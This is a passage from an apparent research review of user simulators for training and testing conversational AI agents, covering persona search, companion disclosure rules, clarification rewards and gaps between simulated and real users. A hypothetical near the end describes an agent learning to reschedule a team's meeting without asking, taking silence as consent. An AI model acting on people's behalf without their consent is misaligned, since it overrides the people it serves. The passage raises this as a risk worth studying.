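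With these profiles, the agent's τ-bench scores fell by 3.2 percentage points on airline tasks and 3.5 on shopping tasks. The change ranged from a loss of 15.5 points to a gain of 7.3, depending on the simulator. The simulator caused some of the failures. In one task, the customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling, but with a hesitant profile, the simulator agreed to cancel at the first attempt.

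A profile mostly describes how someone writes, and much less how they react. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) explains the risk of adding a reaction as a fixed trait, using the example of a frustrated user booking a flight. In the records, the user may have become frustrated because the agent was unhelpful. A simulator told to be frustrated may stay that way however well the agent does, and then the agent can't learn anything from its annoyance. The paper proposes using only traits that users have before the conversation starts, or updating the simulator's state at every turn based on what has happened so far. Shim and colleagues' impatient user is a hand-written version of the second idea.

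### Searching for personas

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* lets human data decide which personas to keep. A language model writes a program that generates personas, the personas talk to an agent, and another model suggests improvements to the program. This repeats for up to 70 rounds. The score of each program is

*λ* × human-likeness + (1 − *λ*) × coverage.

Human-likeness is a classifier's estimate of the probability that a conversation came from a real user, based on 19 features such as message length and pushback. Coverage measures how well the personas as a group span the range of real users, which keeps the search from settling on one convincing character. For customer service, the real users are the participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues. The simulator never trains on what they wrote, but information about them affects which personas are selected.

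The table gives the average human-likeness and a version of the User-Sim Index without outcomes and ratings.

| User | Shopping: human-likeness | Shopping: index | WildChat: human-likeness | WildChat: index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.95 | 87.8 | 0.99 | 81.4 |
| Default simulator | 0.11 | 35.1 | 0.07 | 37.3 |
| Ten personas from a single prompt | 0.29 | 37.2 | 0.32 | 33.0 |
| Searched personas | 0.78 | 76.5 | 0.99 | 49.7 |

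Asking a model for ten different personas hardly helped, while the search more than doubled the index on shopping tasks. The search found instructions such as leaving the order number out of the first message and answering only one question at a time. A search that started from polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient personas did about as well, so the difficult behaviour came from the human data rather than the researchers' starting list. In a blind test with 16 raters, the personas from the search passed as human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real users and 46.5% for the default simulator.

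The WildChat results are less reassuring, because the classifier scored the searched personas as human as real people even though their index was more than 30 points lower than real people's. The classifier had learned to distinguish people from the default simulator, and personas can apparently score well on it without behaving much like people. Gul and colleagues had a similar problem with a detector they trained only once.

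*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* also tested trained agents with people. One agent learned from successful conversations with the default simulator, the other from a mixture that included searched personas. In 239 chats with 36 people, the agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of its tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other. Unwanted actions fell from 18.6% to 10.2%. This is encouraging, but if each agent had half the chats, the difference in success is only about eight chats and could easily be chance. However, an analysis that accounted for the tasks found twice the odds of success. Participants also saw cards suggesting what they might say next, so their behaviour was not entirely their own.

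*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for personas that make the agent fail. One model proposes personas, another acts them out, and the agent's failures determine which ones are kept. No human data guides the search. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the personas found this way lowered its score in all 12 settings, by a median of 16.1 points.

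Such a search could easily reward simulated customers who make the task impossible, since one who gives the wrong order number can make any agent fail. Xie and colleagues therefore use judge models to check that the user sticks to the goal and the facts. When they compared methods, at most 2.5% of the failed conversations with their personas contained a simulator error that affected the task. They also audited τ-Trait, a set of simulators with hand-picked traits such as impatience, and found such errors in 28.0% of 872 conversations. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* used four τ-Trait simulators to show that its trained agent copes better with difficult users, so simulator errors may have caused some of the failures in that test.

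The personas that Xie and colleagues found were also closer to human behaviour than the default users, although nobody had selected them for this. This is probably because the default users are so compliant that many kinds of difficulty make them more realistic. Being more realistic doesn't make the personas a fair sample of customers. They are good for finding an agent's weaknesses, but an agent trained only with them might learn to treat every customer as difficult. Xie and colleagues didn't train an agent with them.

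### Information that the agent has to earn

If a simulated user answers everything, an agent can do well just by asking a lot of questions. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test for AI companions, uses a simulated user who reveals personal matters only when the companion has earned it. Liu, He and colleagues (2026) set out the rules for disclosure in detail in *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation*.

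The user's trust has five levels, from 0 to 4. At levels 0 and 1, the user sticks to facts. If the companion accurately reflects a feeling without judging it or rushing to give advice, trust rises to level 2 and the user may talk about feelings. Doing this for at least two exchanges raises trust to level 3. Level 4, where the user may reveal their deepest vulnerabilities, also requires the companion to handle an earlier disclosure without avoiding it or lecturing. A lecture or a judgement lowers trust by one level and makes the user guarded about the subject. A bland reply lowers trust to level 1 if it was higher.

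Under these rules, a lecture at level 4 reduces trust to level 3, but a bland reply reduces it to level 1. A lecture also makes the user guarded, but it is far from obvious that people would rather be lectured than get a dull answer. An agent trained with this user could learn this mistake along with the sensible parts of the rules.

The rules draw on social penetration theory, a psychological account of how people gradually open up to one another, so they contain some general information about people. Liu and colleagues measured how often a simulated user disclosed feelings to a good companion but not to a bad one, minus how often the reverse happened. A simulator trained on artificial conversations that followed the rules scored 0.61, while one trained only on real conversations scored 0.08. The companion's conduct in the real conversations was rated good only 2.28% of the time, so they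 contain few examples of how people respond to a good companion.

Liu and colleagues also compared the rules with 999 real conversations. People tended to reveal deeper matters after the companion had met the conditions, but how far the companion got didn't reliably predict how much they revealed. People may also confide in an AI more readily than the rules allow. Liu and colleagues call the rules a specification, not a description of how people behave. They used the simulator to test companions, not to train them.

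A much simpler rule has already produced an agent that helps people. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask questions before it generates an image. They take a very detailed description, hide some of the details and turn the rest into a short request. The simulated user knows the whole description but answers only what the assistant asks, and its patience varies. The reward is the share of the hidden details that the assistant recovers,

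*u* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>χ<sub>i</sub>* / Σ *w<sub>i</sub>*,

where both sums run over the hidden details, *w<sub>i</sub>* is the importance of detail *i*, and *χ<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the assistant's final description contains it and 0 otherwise. Recovering two of three equally important details earns 0.67.

In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained assistant helped them match a reference image more closely than the untrained one did, with fewer questions and in less time. M R and colleagues used no records of human conversation and assumed only that people leave things out, answer when asked and eventually run out of patience. The assistant's success depended on the hidden details, so the simulated user didn't have to react realistically to a tactless question. A hand-built simulator is more likely to be enough for tasks like this than for norms, where the agent has to learn the reaction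 itself.

### Variety and accuracy

A set of simulated users can be wrong by leaving out things people do or by including things they don't do. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* measures the two errors separately. It sorts conversations into groups by the user's behaviour. If *P*(*c*) is the share of real users in group *c* and *Q*(*c*) the share of simulated ones, the errors are

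omission: Σ *P*(*c*) log(*P*(*c*) / *Q*(*c*)),

invention: Σ *Q*(*c*) log(*Q*(*c*) / *P*(*c*)).

For example, if 20% of people reveal their request bit by bit but only 1% of simulated users do, that group adds 0.2 × log 20, or about 0.6, to the first sum. If 1% of people and 20% of simulated users make theatrical complaints, those complaints add the same amount to the second.

The best of 24 simulators still behaved very differently from real users. On a combined measure where 0 means no difference, it scored 0.246 for coding conversations, while two groups of real users scored 0.028 against each other. Two simulators with different strengths, used together, resembled real users more closely than either did alone. But most of the simulators behaved similarly, so a second one may not add much variety.

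Variety can be enough if the set includes partners who react roughly as people do, and if the agent can tell which kind of partner it has. The agent then learns to adapt, as the agents trained with many conventions did in the kitchen game. Otherwise, it faces the problem in the earlier invented team chat example, where moving a meeting without asking is worthwhile only if silence means consent more than 90% of the time.

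Suppose the agent practises with ten simulated teams in which that figure ranges from 91% to 99%. Although the teams differ, the agent learns to go ahead with all of them, and it will do the same with the human team, where the figure is 30%. Now suppose that one simulated team in 20 is like the human team and that the figure for the others is 95%. If the agent can identify the unusual team from the conversation, it can learn to ask that team and go ahead with the rest. If it can't, it learns from the average, which is 91.75%, and still always goes ahead. If half the teams were like the human one, the average would be 62.5% and the agent would learn to ask. When partners look alike, a developer therefore has to get the proportions roughly right, which requires some knowledge of people.

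Changing the instructions may not be enough to make a simulated partner behave like a real person. *AutoSim* (2026) tried several ways to make a simulated search user write less formally, including showing it real messages. These changed the average features of the sessions, but a classifier given one simulated and one real session could still tell them apart at least 85% of the time. Changing the model's parameters closed the gap. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) argues that developers could avoid many of these repairs by starting from a base model instead of an assistant.

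When no simulated partner in the set follows the human norm, researchers have to find out what people do. Phan and colleagues did this on a small scale by taking the 13 difficult behaviours for their simulator from real conversations.

### Keeping people in the loop

The easiest way to involve real people is to start each practice conversation with a real user's first message. Suh and colleagues tried this, and it improved the assistant more than adding personas did. But the simulator writes everything after that message, so the conversation can still drift from what a person would do.

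Suh and colleagues therefore propose also starting from later points in real conversations and simulating only a few turns from each. They haven't tested this, although their training on single replies to recorded conversations, the shortest possible version, worked well on WildBench. However, an agent that practises only a few turns at a time may not learn how an early mistake affects the rest of the conversation.

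They also warn that a simulator has to stay realistic as the agent changes, and suggest retraining it repeatedly or building one that can estimate its own uncertainty. *Controllable User Simulation* proposes giving the simulator information about the agent it is talking to. None of these methods supplies human reactions to the agent's new habits.

Developers could collect such reactions by pausing training to let a small group of people use the current agent. They would then add any reactions the simulator failed to predict to the records and retrain the simulator before continuing. The recent studies that tested their agents with people did so only after training and didn't use the results to correct the simulator.

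Regular tests with people would add some expense, but a manageable amount. By a standard calculation, a developer would need about 720 chats per agent for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 29.5% to 36.4%, the difference in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*. Comparing two agents would therefore take roughly 1,450 chats, while one training run by Suh and colleagues used 100,000 simulated conversations. Finding out how people react to an agent's new habit might take far fewer chats, especially if the developer also asks them what they thought but didn't write.
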